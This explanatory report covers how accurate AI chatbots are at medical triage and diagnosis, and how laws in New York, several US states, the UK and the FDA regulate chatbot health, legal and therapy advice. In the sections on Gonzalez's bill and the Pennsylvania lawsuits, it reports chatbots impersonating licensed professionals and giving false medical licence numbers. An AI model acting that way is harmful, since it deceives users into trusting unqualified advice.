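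The researchers randomly assigned participants to use OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, or to join a control group. Participants in the control group could use any source, and most used a search engine. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The figure for control-group diagnoses comes from Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

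| Who assessed the scenario | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full text | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| People using other sources | More than 40% | No worse than chatbot users |

The models named a relevant condition almost every time, but people using them did so only about a third of the time. Chatbot users did slightly worse at this than the control group, a statistically significant difference, and were no better at choosing what to do.

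For naming the condition, nearly all the loss of accuracy occurred in communication between the model and the user. For choosing the action, the models were wrong in more than 40% of cases even when given every fact, and the error rate was about 12 percentage points higher for people using them. Perfect communication would therefore have fixed most of the diagnoses but left many people with bad advice about whether to go to hospital.

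One limitation of the trial is that the participants weren't ill. Someone with stomach pain can describe it without having read about it first, and has more reason to keep asking. But she may also be frightened and leave out more. We can't tell from the trial which effect is larger.

### Where the information was lost

About half of the mistakes seemed to come from what users typed, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. One participant told the chatbot about severe stomach pains lasting an hour, and it suggested indigestion. The participant had left out the location and frequency of the pain, which were given in the scenario and would probably have pointed to gallstones.

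Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants had the same scenario, a bleed on the brain, and both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One described a "terrible headache", and the model said it might be a migraine and suggested resting in a dark room. The other wrote that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, and the model told that person to seek emergency care.

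This example is slightly unfair to GPT-4o, because only the second user mentioned that the headache started suddenly, which is an important warning sign, and a doctor would also have found that message more alarming. But a doctor who heard about the stiff neck and sensitivity to light would surely have asked the first patient when the headache began, whereas GPT-4o gave advice that could have killed the patient.

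Even when the chatbot had enough information, it often mixed good suggestions with poor ones. Users struggled to tell them apart, and some ignored a correct diagnosis. When researchers test a model alone, it gets credit for listing the right condition among several, but a user has to pick the right one from the list.

The Star reports OpenAI's objection that it had phased out the tested model and that newer models are much better at health questions. According to the company's data, they are also about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Asking more questions addresses the right weakness, but how much it helps depends on how often the old model asked. If the old model asked a question in 5% of conversations, the new ones would do so in 30%, and most users would still have to work out for themselves what matters.

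Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. These models would very likely do better at choosing the right action when given the full text, and they should recover some of the facts that users leave out by asking questions. It is less clear that users have become better at choosing between good and bad suggestions. It is therefore unknown whether people using a current assistant make better decisions than people using a search engine.

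### Missed emergencies

Much of what people want from a health chatbot is triage, which means deciding how urgently somebody needs care. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice for patients, cites a KFF survey in which 41% of people who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. A chatbot can under-triage, by telling a person with an emergency to wait at home, or over-triage, by telling a healthy person to see a doctor.

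The best-known independent test of a health product is Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues' *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its health feature, in January 2026 and opened it more widely to American users in July. The researchers, mostly at Mount Sinai in New York, tested it two days after the launch, when it ran on a version of GPT-5-mini.

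They wrote 60 patient descriptions and presented each in 16 variations, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a friend who said it was nothing serious. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels:

- A: stay at home and keep an eye on the symptoms
- B: book an appointment for some time in the coming weeks
- C: get seen by a doctor in the next day or two
- D: leave for an emergency department immediately

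Three physicians had set the correct level beforehand. The main results come from the half of the descriptions for which only one level was right. ChatGPT Health was right 93.0% of the time at level B and 76.9% at level C, but only 35.2% at level A and 48.4% at level D. In 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), it under-triaged the case, each time to level C. Its errors at level A were mostly recommendations for a scheduled appointment that wasn't needed, and none were recommendations to go to an emergency department.

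The 64 emergency responses covered only two conditions, severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, none of ChatGPT Health's 128 responses under-triaged the patient. Across all six conditions, 33 of 192 responses did, or 17%. Both this figure and the 52% for the first two conditions depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither is the rate at which ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general.

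The explanations that came with the asthma answers are more worrying than the percentage. ChatGPT Health described a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of inadequate breathing, but added that it did not prove immediate respiratory failure and recommended waiting. Because the answer included the relevant fact, a test of medical knowledge alone would not find this kind of mistake.

The opinions of friends and relatives also influenced the advice in borderline cases. When one of them had played down (or sometimes exaggerated) the symptoms, the recommendation changed in 13.3% of responses, up from 3.3%. Most of the changed recommendations were still within the range the physicians considered acceptable.

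The product's suicide warning, a banner with a crisis helpline, appeared for only 4 of 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts, and it appeared less reliably when the person had a method in mind. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 variations of the basic description but in none of the 16 that added normal blood test results, which should have made no difference. This failure is probably the hardest to defend, because recognizing it doesn't require a fine judgment about urgency.

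OpenAI's spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". In a statement reported in eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, the company said the product is meant for conversations in which users ask follow-up questions and add context. The test did allow only one message, and the model was told to choose a level even if it would normally ask something first.

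Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much this matters. They gave the same 60 descriptions to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though not to ChatGPT Health itself. On the four emergency descriptions, the under-triage rate depended heavily on the format:

| Format | Emergencies under-triaged |
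|---|---|
| Original wording and instructions | 17% |
| Patient's own style, answer in prose | 50% |
| Patient's own style, answer as one letter | 21% |

The two lower rows use identical patient messages. When answering in prose, the tested models typically told the patient to get seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a home test result was bad or the patient couldn't do the test. Two language models converted each prose answer into a letter and classed this advice as C. When the tested models had to pick a letter themselves, they usually picked D.

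An earlier experiment by the same team found the opposite effect. With a different asthma description, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended it in all 25 of its prose answers. Requiring a letter therefore does not consistently make models look better or worse. Because results can change this much for the same patient, they are a poor basis for comparing products.

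The answers counted as correct are also open to dispute. A physician who reviewed some of the hardest cases thought the emergency department was not the only defensible choice for the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences. The same physician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe. Three physicians had agreed closely on the original levels, so the disagreement, though it comes from only one reviewer, shows that expert consensus can depend on which experts are asked.

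OpenAI's objection is partly right. In the prose answers, 60% of the advice depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% of the answers asked the patient a direct question. A test that stops after one message leaves out the rest of the conversation. But OpenAI's argument assumes that the conversation would go well, and the Oxford trial gives reason to doubt this. Ramaswamy and colleagues also argue that real users will probably provide worse information than the carefully written descriptions in their test. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reasonably propose scripting the patient's answers in advance, so that the model can ask its questions before anyone scores its advice.

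Other recent tests suggest that missed emergencies have become less common but haven't disappeared. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a blinded test of questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. ChatGPT's rate was 8%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

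In psychiatry, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested each of 15 chatbots on 112 patient descriptions and found 23 cases in which a chatbot rated an emergency as less urgent than it was. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23, but they also did so in 95.6% of all their answers, so users can't rely on that rating to identify doubtful advice.

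### Comparisons with doctors and nurses

An assistant that misses some emergencies may still be better than the person who would otherwise decide. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared ChatGPT 4o, Grok 3 and nurses on about 1,500 children in emergency care, using physicians' assessments as the standard. ChatGPT agreed with the physicians in 76.1% of cases, while the nurses agreed in 53.1% and Grok in 47.0%.

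This is a good result for a model that is now old, and it shows how much depends on what the model is compared with. A parent using ChatGPT at home might not do as well, because emergency departments collect symptoms and measurements in an organised way, while a parent has to decide what to mention. Grok's result also shows that "AI" is too broad a category to be useful when deciding what to trust, because one assistant did better than the nurses and another did worse on the same children.

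Doctors can also benefit from a model's help. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with help from a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Working alone, they got 215 of 736 answers wrong. With the model's help, corrections outnumbered new errors by nearly five to one, which works out at roughly 110 wrong answers corrected and 22 right answers changed to wrong ones.

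The physicians were able to pick out the good advice, which many of the Oxford participants failed to do. Their training probably helped, but they also had an easier task, because they worked on prepared questions and didn't have to discover which facts the model needed. The study supports giving assistants to professionals, who can check the advice, much more strongly than it supports letting the public rely on assistants alone. Even the physicians accepted some wrong answers that they would have avoided without help.

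Researchers have begun to test these systems in clinics. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) took place in a primary care clinic. A feasibility study mainly tests whether a tool can work in practice, so a larger trial would be needed to show whether it benefits patients.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) used the Google Health App to help patients prepare for an upcoming appointment. Patients chose what they wanted help with, such as questions to ask or their relevant medical history, and then talked to the assistant. All three groups used the same app, and only the assistant's hidden instructions differed. The trial can show which of these instructions work best, but no group prepared without the app. The task is also safer than triage, since the patient is about to see a doctor who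 can correct any mistakes.

Some of the researchers who found the worst failures still see a use for these tools. Girish Nadkarni, the senior researcher on the ChatGPT Health study, told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real" because many people have limited access to care. He wants safety testing that shows where the tools fail, so developers can add protections there.

### What a score predicts about patients

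Bean and colleagues checked whether they could have predicted their results without human participants, using either multiple-choice medical questions or simulated users, in which a language model plays the patient. Neither predicted how the chatbots would fail with real people. The trial covered only three chatbots, so scores might still have some predictive value across a wider range of models, but it shows that a chatbot can score very high without benefiting its users.

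A simple calculation shows why. Ignoring people who would have reached the right answer anyway:

share of right decisions = (share of users who give the key facts) × (share of those who then get the right advice) × (share of those who follow it)

If 60% of users give the key facts, the model gives the right advice to 95% of them, and 60% of those follow it, then 34% of all users make the right decision. These figures are invented, apart from the 95%, but the result is about the same as the trial's for naming the condition. Improving the model from 95% to 100% would raise the share of right decisions only to 36%. If the model instead asked better questions, so that 90% of users gave the key facts, the share would rise to 51%.

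Most question sets measure only the middle factor, which was already close to its maximum for diagnosis in 2024. HealthBench also rewards models that ask for context, so a higher score may reflect some improvement in the first factor. But no published evidence connects HealthBench scores with the decisions of real users, and its criteria can't measure whether someone follows good advice.

On triage questions, the models in the Oxford study recommended the right action only 56.3% of the time, so better models could have made a real difference to users. Triage scores should therefore be more informative than diagnosis scores, provided the triage results don't depend on whether the model answers with a letter or in prose.

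Simulated patients can still help researchers find weaknesses. *AIPatient Arena* (2026), which tests models in simulated consultations based on health records, found that models that conversed well did not always make reliable clinical decisions. GPT-5.5 scored clearly higher than GPT-4o for diagnosis (3.55 versus 2.69, on what appears to be a five-point scale), but a simulated patient may answer a question that a real one would misunderstand.

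Even the Oxford trial went no further than asking people to decide what to do about an invented illness, so it didn't measure health outcomes. The harm from a wrong decision also varies, since waiting a day is usually safe with a mild infection but can be fatal with a bleed on the brain. To estimate the effect on patients, researchers would have to follow people with real symptoms, record what they did after using an assistant, and compare them with similar people who used something else.

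For now, medical test scores are more useful for ruling assistants out than for approving them. A model that gives dangerous advice when it has all the facts is unlikely to be safe for users with fewer facts. But even when a model gives excellent advice with all the facts, its users may do no better than people with a search engine.

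## Rules that turn on who gives the advice

Most laws on professional advice depend on whether the adviser holds a licence, not on test scores or error rates. Someone without a licence who sells legal advice may be breaking the law even if the advice is correct. A lawyer's client can sue her for bad advice, but she isn't practising illegally by giving it. Licensing works tolerably well for people because a licence usually means training, oversight and insurance. But chatbots can't get a licence, so the same rule would ban both a chatbot that is wrong one time in four and one that is wrong one time in twenty.

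New York's legislature has considered stopping chatbots from giving any advice that would require a licence, and several other states have banned AI therapy. The UK's financial regulator doesn't treat what general-purpose assistants tell users as regulated advice.

### New York Senate Bill S7263

State senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced S7263 in April 2025. The bill has two versions, and much of the published criticism is about the first.

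That version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would forbid the "proprietor" of a chatbot to let it give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would break licensing law if it came from a human. A court would apply this test by imagining that an unlicensed human had written the chatbot's answer. If that person would have committed unlicensed practice, the proprietor would violate the act, whether or not the answer was right.

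The bill refers to two state licensing laws. Article 15 of the Judiciary Law reserves legal practice for admitted attorneys, and the Education Law makes it a crime to practise certain other professions without a licence. The bill lists 13 Education Law articles by number only. They cover medicine, dentistry, veterinary medicine, physical therapy, pharmacy, nursing, podiatry, optometry, engineering and land surveying, architecture, psychology, social work, and mental health counselling and related therapies. Accountancy isn't on the list, and investment advisers are regulated under other laws, so the bill would not cover most tax and investment questions unless answering them amounted to practising law.

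A proprietor is any person, business or public body that "owns, operates or deploys" a chatbot, but not a developer that licenses its technology to a proprietor. If a bank builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model, the bank is the proprietor and OpenAI isn't. OpenAI appears to be the proprietor of ChatGPT itself, because it operates that chatbot.

Anyone harmed could sue for actual damages, and a proprietor that had wilfully broken the rule would also pay the plaintiff's legal fees. Error rates play no part in the ban, but they would affect how much a proprietor owed in damages. A tenant who moved out because a chatbot wrongly told her to could claim the cost of moving, but she would have no loss to claim for if the answer had been correct. Suppose a chatbot answers a million legal questions, 5% of the answers are wrong, and 1% of the people who get a wrong answer lose $2,000 each by acting on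 it. If they all sued and won, the proprietor would owe $1 million in damages. Halving the error rate would halve that amount.

Under the bill, a proprietor also can't escape liability merely by telling users that they are talking to a machine. This follows from how licensing works for people, where someone who gives unlicensed medical treatment usually can't defend himself by saying the patient knew he wasn't a doctor, because the law protects patients who can't judge the treatment for themselves.

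The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) was originally directed at the advice chatbots give. The Senate heavily amended the bill in May 2026, and it is now directed at chatbots that pose as professionals.

| | First version (April 2025) | Amended version (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | "Proprietor", including public bodies | "Operator", meaning a person or business |
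| What the bill forbids | Advice that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it | Knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional |
| Who can enforce it | Anyone with a loss | The attorney general |
| What a violation costs | Actual damages, plus legal fees if wilful | Up to $15,000 a day |
| Does a notice that the chatbot is a machine protect the company? | No | No |
| Is there an exception for users who get around the safeguards? | No | Yes, if they do so intentionally |

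The amended bill has even less to do with error rates than the original, because the attorney general could seek penalties without showing that anybody had lost money. It no longer includes the right to sue for damages, though its title still refers to "liability for damages".

Neither house has passed the bill. LegiScan's record of the bill, *NY S07263* (2025), shows that it reached its third reading in March 2026 and went back to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June. The same thing had happened in June 2025, and the bill returned the following January. The New York State Assembly's version, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), has the same wording as the amended Senate bill and reached its third reading on 1 June. New York's legislature works in two-year sessions, so supporters will have to reintroduce the bill unless both houses pass it before the end of 2026.

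New York did enact a different chatbot law in October. It bans a dozen kinds of "unsafe" features when companion chatbots talk to children, and does not address professional licences (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

### The bill and the tenant's question

Suppose the tenant with the eviction notice lives in New York, where a landlord who won't renew a lease must generally give 30, 60 or 90 days' notice, depending on how long the tenant has lived there and the length of the lease. She might get three answers from a chatbot:

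- It explains the 30, 60 and 90 day periods and when each applies.
- She adds that she has lived there for three years, and it replies that she should get 90 days.
- She uploads the notice, and it tells her that the notice is invalid because it gives only 60 days, so she doesn't have to leave yet.

The first answer is probably lawful even under the original bill, because a housing guide could print the same three notice periods. In 1967, New York's highest court ruled that publishing a popular guide to avoiding probate was not practising law, because the guide was written for the general public and did not advise a particular person.

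The third answer looks like legal advice. Section 478 of New York's Judiciary Law, *Practicing or appearing as attorney-at-law without being admitted and registered* (2014), bars unlicensed people from practising law. The state's highest court has interpreted practice to include giving legal advice as well as appearing in court, according to a New York ruling in Leagle, a database of court decisions.

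The second answer is hard to classify. The chatbot has applied the law to the tenant's own facts, but she could have worked out the same result from the first answer. The bill doesn't define "substantive", and the law firm Perkins Coie, in *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, expects the line between general information and professional practice to be very complex and to depend on the facts of each case. The bill also refers to what would be illegal "if taken by a natural person", which grammatically fits an action but not a response or a piece of information. A court would presumably apply the condition to all three, since otherwise the bill would ban every substantive answer on any subject.

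A cautious company would probably stop at the first answer. This would protect the tenant from a wrong answer of the third kind, which could lead to her losing her home, but it would also deny her a correct one, which she needs most.

Under the amended bill, all three answers are lawful as long as the chatbot doesn't pose as a lawyer. The uncertainty is now about what counts as posing. If the tenant types "act as my lawyer" and the chatbot's reply opens with "As your attorney", it may have impersonated a fictitious lawyer. The exception for users who intentionally get around the safeguards may not apply, because the tenant made an ordinary request and the chatbot complied.

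The amended bill bans only "knowingly" permitting impersonation. It treats every operator as knowing that a chatbot can't lawfully practise a profession, but doesn't specify whether the operator must also know that its chatbot is posing as a lawyer in a particular conversation. That question could decide nearly every case involving a company with hundreds of millions of users.

### The arguments over the bill

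In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez (2026) argues that a chatbot that claims a licence it doesn't have should be held to the same standard as a person who does so. A person who poses as a doctor faces criminal liability if their advice makes someone ill. Gonzalez points to documented cases of chatbots giving users false medical licence numbers.

The memo that accompanied the bill had a broader aim, which *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026) quotes as ensuring that "professional advice is provided only by human professionals". A chatbot that openly describes itself as software and gives excellent advice would be acceptable under Gonzalez's argument but not under the memo's. Gonzalez wrote in March that users could still get general information and advice as long as the chatbot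 didn't present itself as a licensed professional. The bill had no such condition at the time, but her description fits the amended version.

The most detailed criticism of the first version is *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), a Bloomberg Government opinion article by Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who also runs an AI company. Roberts objects that a bill described as a ban on impersonation would impose penalties even if the chatbot had never claimed to be a lawyer. He expects companies to respond by removing useful features, which would hurt people who can't afford a lawyer and represent themselves in court.

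This seems to be his strongest objection, because a ban does little to help a tenant who can't pay for a lawyer and would otherwise have to guess.

Some of his other points are weaker. He argues that section 478 applies only to natural persons, so courts would have to pretend a machine is a human lawyer. But courts often apply hypothetical tests, and New York's section 495 already forbids corporations to hold themselves out to the public as entitled to give legal advice. He also treats ChatGPT as exempt because the bill excludes developers that license their technology. That is right for other companies' products built on OpenAI's models, but probably wrong for ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs itself.

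Yolin doubts that the first version would do much to reduce unlicensed practice and expects it mainly to expose companies to more lawsuits. *Nationwide Wave Ahead?*, a commentary by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, raises the problem of chatbots in patient portals, which give patients tailored information while a licensed doctor is still involved in their care. The bill has no rule for such cases.

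Lawyers have an obvious interest in keeping competitors out. In its *Memorandum in Support* (2026), a committee of the New York State Bar Association supports the bill but objects to covering so many professions at once. The association as a whole has not adopted the memorandum. The committee would start with the areas where public health, safety or constitutional rights are most at stake, and it notes that other states have often begun with mental health.

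### State laws against AI therapy

The Becker's Behavioral Health article *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists seven states with laws restricting AI therapy chatbots. Illinois and Nevada acted in 2025, and Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont followed in 2026. Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026) lists the same seven in November. An earlier map in MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) shows five states, including Idaho and Utah, which aren't among the seven.

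The counts differ because some of the laws ban offering AI therapy to the public, while others only ban misleading claims about it.

| State | What the law forbids | Does it ban offering AI therapy? | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | Yes | 2025 |
| Nevada | Claiming that AI can provide professional mental health care, or offering AI "specifically programmed" to provide it | Yes, for purpose-built systems | July 2025 |
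| Vermont | Companies offering mental health services, including through AI, unless a professional provides them | Yes, with an exception for approved research | June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Developing or deploying AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional | No | July 2026 |
| Maine | Offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it | Yes | July 2026 |
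| Colorado | Presenting AI as a therapist or as equivalent to one, and certain uses of AI by therapists | No | August 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Offering therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | Yes | January 2027 |

The entries for Rhode Island and Tennessee rely on Becker's Behavioral Health, and the one for Maine also draws on JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). On this reading, five of the seven states ban offering AI therapy. The counts usually leave out Nebraska, but Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* describes a Nebraska law similar to Tennessee's, which forbids a chatbot service from presenting itself as designed to provide professional mental health care.

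The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) bars therapists from letting AI treat clients unless the therapists take part in real time, and bars everyone from implying that an AI system's output is equivalent to a licensed therapist's services. It exempts wellness tools that don't diagnose or treat disorders and that clearly tell users they are no substitute for clinical care. A notice can therefore help protect a company in Colorado, but not under the New York bill. The enacted law doesn't prohibit AI therapy chatbots, although Becker's Behavioral Health says it does. An official summary of an earlier version (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) includes a general ban on offering psychotherapy without a regulated professional, which the enacted law doesn't contain.

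None of these laws was written mainly for general-purpose assistants, and it is often unclear whether they apply. Suppose the tenant tells ChatGPT that she hasn't slept since the notice arrived and asks for help. OpenAI probably wouldn't violate Nevada's law, because ChatGPT isn't "specifically programmed" to provide mental health care. Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* is broader. It defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, and a conversation that calms her down might improve hers. But the act exempts self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy, and a court could well decide that ChatGPT's answer is closer to those materials than to therapy.

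The laws also make almost no allowance for evidence that a system works. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) forbids a company to state that its system can provide professional mental health care, even if the company can prove it, with a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation. A different part of the act requires a policy on how school counsellors may use AI, which must include a way to examine the tools' accuracy and effectiveness.

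In Illinois, the amount of harm affects the fine, which can reach $10,000 per violation, but not whether the company has broken the law. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the most weight to evidence. It allows AI services as part of a study that an ethics board has approved, and it lets mental health professionals prescribe or recommend products that the federal Food and Drug Administration has authorised.

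Vermont's definition of a mental health professional includes "nonlicensed" psychotherapists, whom the state keeps on a roster and allows to offer therapy on their own. The rule there depends on whether the therapist is a person, so a chatbot may not offer therapy on its own, however well it does in trials.

The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the Nevada law could deny residents a safe and effective new treatment. That is possible, but it assumes the treatment works. The Oxford trial gives reason to doubt this, since a model's good answers did not lead its users to good decisions. The better criticism is that most of these laws give developers no way to show that their products are safe.

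### Lawsuits under existing law

Some states have acted without waiting for new laws. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters, after a state task force had spent months looking for chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that a key part of the state's argument is that a bot on the site gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number.

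Reporters at the news organisation Spotlight PA found the same problem on five other sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI), where characters gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when asked. In some cases the reporter first had to create a doctor character by writing a description. The test therefore shows that these sites fail to prevent false claims, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users come across them.

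A state can most easily bring a case against a chatbot that gives a false licence number, because the claim is false even if the medical advice is sound, and nobody has to decide where information ends and advice begins. The same argument would help little against an assistant that is identified as software and then tells a patient which drug to take.

A lawsuit against OpenAI tests that harder question for law. In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman who was trying to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. Nippon was the opponent of the woman who took the advice, and it complained about the cost of responding to her court filings. A better chatbot might not reduce that cost, since well-drafted filings also need a response.

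States can also avoid the licensing question by using consumer protection law. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. A deception claim depends on what the company led people to believe, so a state can bring one without proving that a chatbot practised a profession.

### Financial advice in the UK

In the UK, a firm generally needs authorisation to carry on a regulated financial activity as a business. Recommending that a client buy or sell a particular investment is one such activity. The legal boundary between activities that need authorisation and those that don't is called the regulatory perimeter. According to *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (Fatchett, 2026), the FCA's published position is that people who use general-purpose assistants are not receiving regulated financial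 advice.

There is a reasonable case for not treating general-purpose chatbots as financial advisers. OpenAI didn't set up ChatGPT as an investment adviser, and its answers depend heavily on what users ask. Search engines also lead people to investment tips without becoming financial advisers. Treating every assistant as an adviser might force developers to block all questions about money, even useful ones such as what a pension is.

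Fatchett, a solicitor, argues that the FCA's conclusion needs serious scrutiny, and he tested it by asking several widely available models for specific financial advice. He notes that the FCA itself has warned that these systems can give misleading, inaccurate or outdated information. He acknowledges "genuine legal complications".

If an assistant tells a user to move her pension into a named fund, she may rely on that advice as much as if an adviser had given it in the same words. When an answer is this specific, the product's general purpose does not seem enough to decide how the rules should treat it.

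The FCA's position also creates an awkward incentive. An authorised firm that builds a careful chatbot to recommend investments has to meet the rules on advice, while a general-purpose assistant that makes the same recommendation less carefully doesn't. The assistant's financial advice is unregulated whether or not it is accurate. New York's first bill also disregarded accuracy, but it would have banned legal advice from chatbots instead of leaving it unregulated.

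### What developers' own terms forbid

Developers have their own rules on professional advice. In October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies barred people from using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Some news reports took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering such questions. OpenAI replied that the model's behaviour hadn't changed.

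OpenAI's policy restricts what users may do with ChatGPT but doesn't limit what ChatGPT may answer. A tenant who uploads her eviction notice may be breaking the terms, but she will normally get an answer. The terms also fit badly with the product, since OpenAI now invites Americans to connect their medical records to ChatGPT.

Such terms could still matter in court. Under the first version of S7263, they would have helped OpenAI little, because the bill banned the answer itself. Under the amended version, an operator isn't liable if a user causes the impersonation by "intentionally circumventing the terms of service" or the safeguards. A company could improve its legal position by writing stricter terms without making its chatbot more accurate. The word "intentionally" limits this, because most people have never read the terms and so can hardly intend to circumvent them.

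### Free speech

In the US, any law that restricts advice may conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Roberts expects serious challenges to S7263 on this ground. Bans on the advice itself are more vulnerable than bans on false claims to hold a licence, which are fairly safe because the Constitution gives little protection to misleading commercial statements. The amended New York bill and the Tennessee law ban such false claims, which are also most of what Pennsylvania is trying to stop.

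The Supreme Court has made such bans harder to defend. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection, though it left states free to regulate professional conduct that only incidentally involves speech. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), it sided with a counsellor who challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. The Court held that the ban, as applied to talk therapy, restricted speech based on viewpoint, and that the lower courts should have reviewed it more strictly.

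That decision doesn't necessarily threaten the AI therapy laws. Colorado's ban allowed counsellors to express one view and not another, while Illinois and Vermont restrict AI therapy whatever its message. But the decision makes it difficult for a state to argue that talk therapy is simply medical treatment and that the First Amendment doesn't apply.

For legal advice, the closest precedent is *Upsolve v. James*. Upsolve, a non-profit organisation, wanted to train non-lawyers to give free advice to New Yorkers facing debt collection lawsuits, mainly on how to fill in a standard form. In 2022, a federal judge stopped the state from enforcing its unlicensed practice rules against them. A federal appeals court overturned that order in September 2025. It agreed that the rules restricted speech, but decided that they did so regardless of its content, so the judge should have applied a less demanding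 test called intermediate scrutiny.

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it did in the early stages of a case against Character.AI. Even if a chatbot has no rights, its developer may have some, and so may users who want to receive the information.

Under intermediate scrutiny, a state has to show that its rule serves an important interest and doesn't restrict substantially more speech than necessary. Error rates could be useful evidence on both points. New York could defend a ban on chatbots' legal advice more easily if tests showed that they often gave tenants answers that could get them evicted. A developer could reply with evidence that its assistant rarely makes such mistakes, that most of the affected tenants would otherwise get no advice, and that a narrower rule would prevent most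 of the harm.

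## Rules that grant permission after testing

Most licensing laws make no allowance for evidence that a chatbot is accurate. Some other rules allow a company to do something otherwise illegal if it gives a regulator satisfactory evidence about its product. Medical device law is the most established example. Utah has tried a version of this with an AI system that renews prescriptions, and England with an AI-based law firm.

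### When software becomes a medical device

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes the legal definition, which covers products "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions" or in treating or preventing disease. Unless the risk is low, the maker generally has to show the FDA that the device is safe and effective for a stated use, or that it is equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA's permission covers only that use.

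Intended use depends mostly on how the maker designs and presents the product. If a company sells an app that asks people about their chest pain and tells them whether to call an ambulance, the app is almost certainly a medical device. ChatGPT can answer the same question, perhaps in the same words, but OpenAI offers it as an assistant for any subject and warns that it doesn't replace a professional's judgment. OpenAI therefore has a decent argument that ChatGPT isn't intended to diagnose anyone, regardless of how often it misses a heart attack.

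The argument that a chatbot is general-purpose gets weaker as developers add health features, such as reading a user's medical records. A disclaimer may not be enough to support it, because the FDA can also consider the company's advertising.

Congress exempted some medical software from device regulation in 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists four criteria the software must meet, one of which rules out analysing medical images. The software must also support a health professional's decisions and let the professional independently review the reasons for a recommendation, so a tool that advises patients directly doesn't qualify. The distinction is sensible because doctors are better placed than patients to catch a mistake, but it creates the same awkward incentive as the FCA's position on financial advice. A carefully tested symptom checker for patients has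 to comply with device law, while a general-purpose assistant may not have to.

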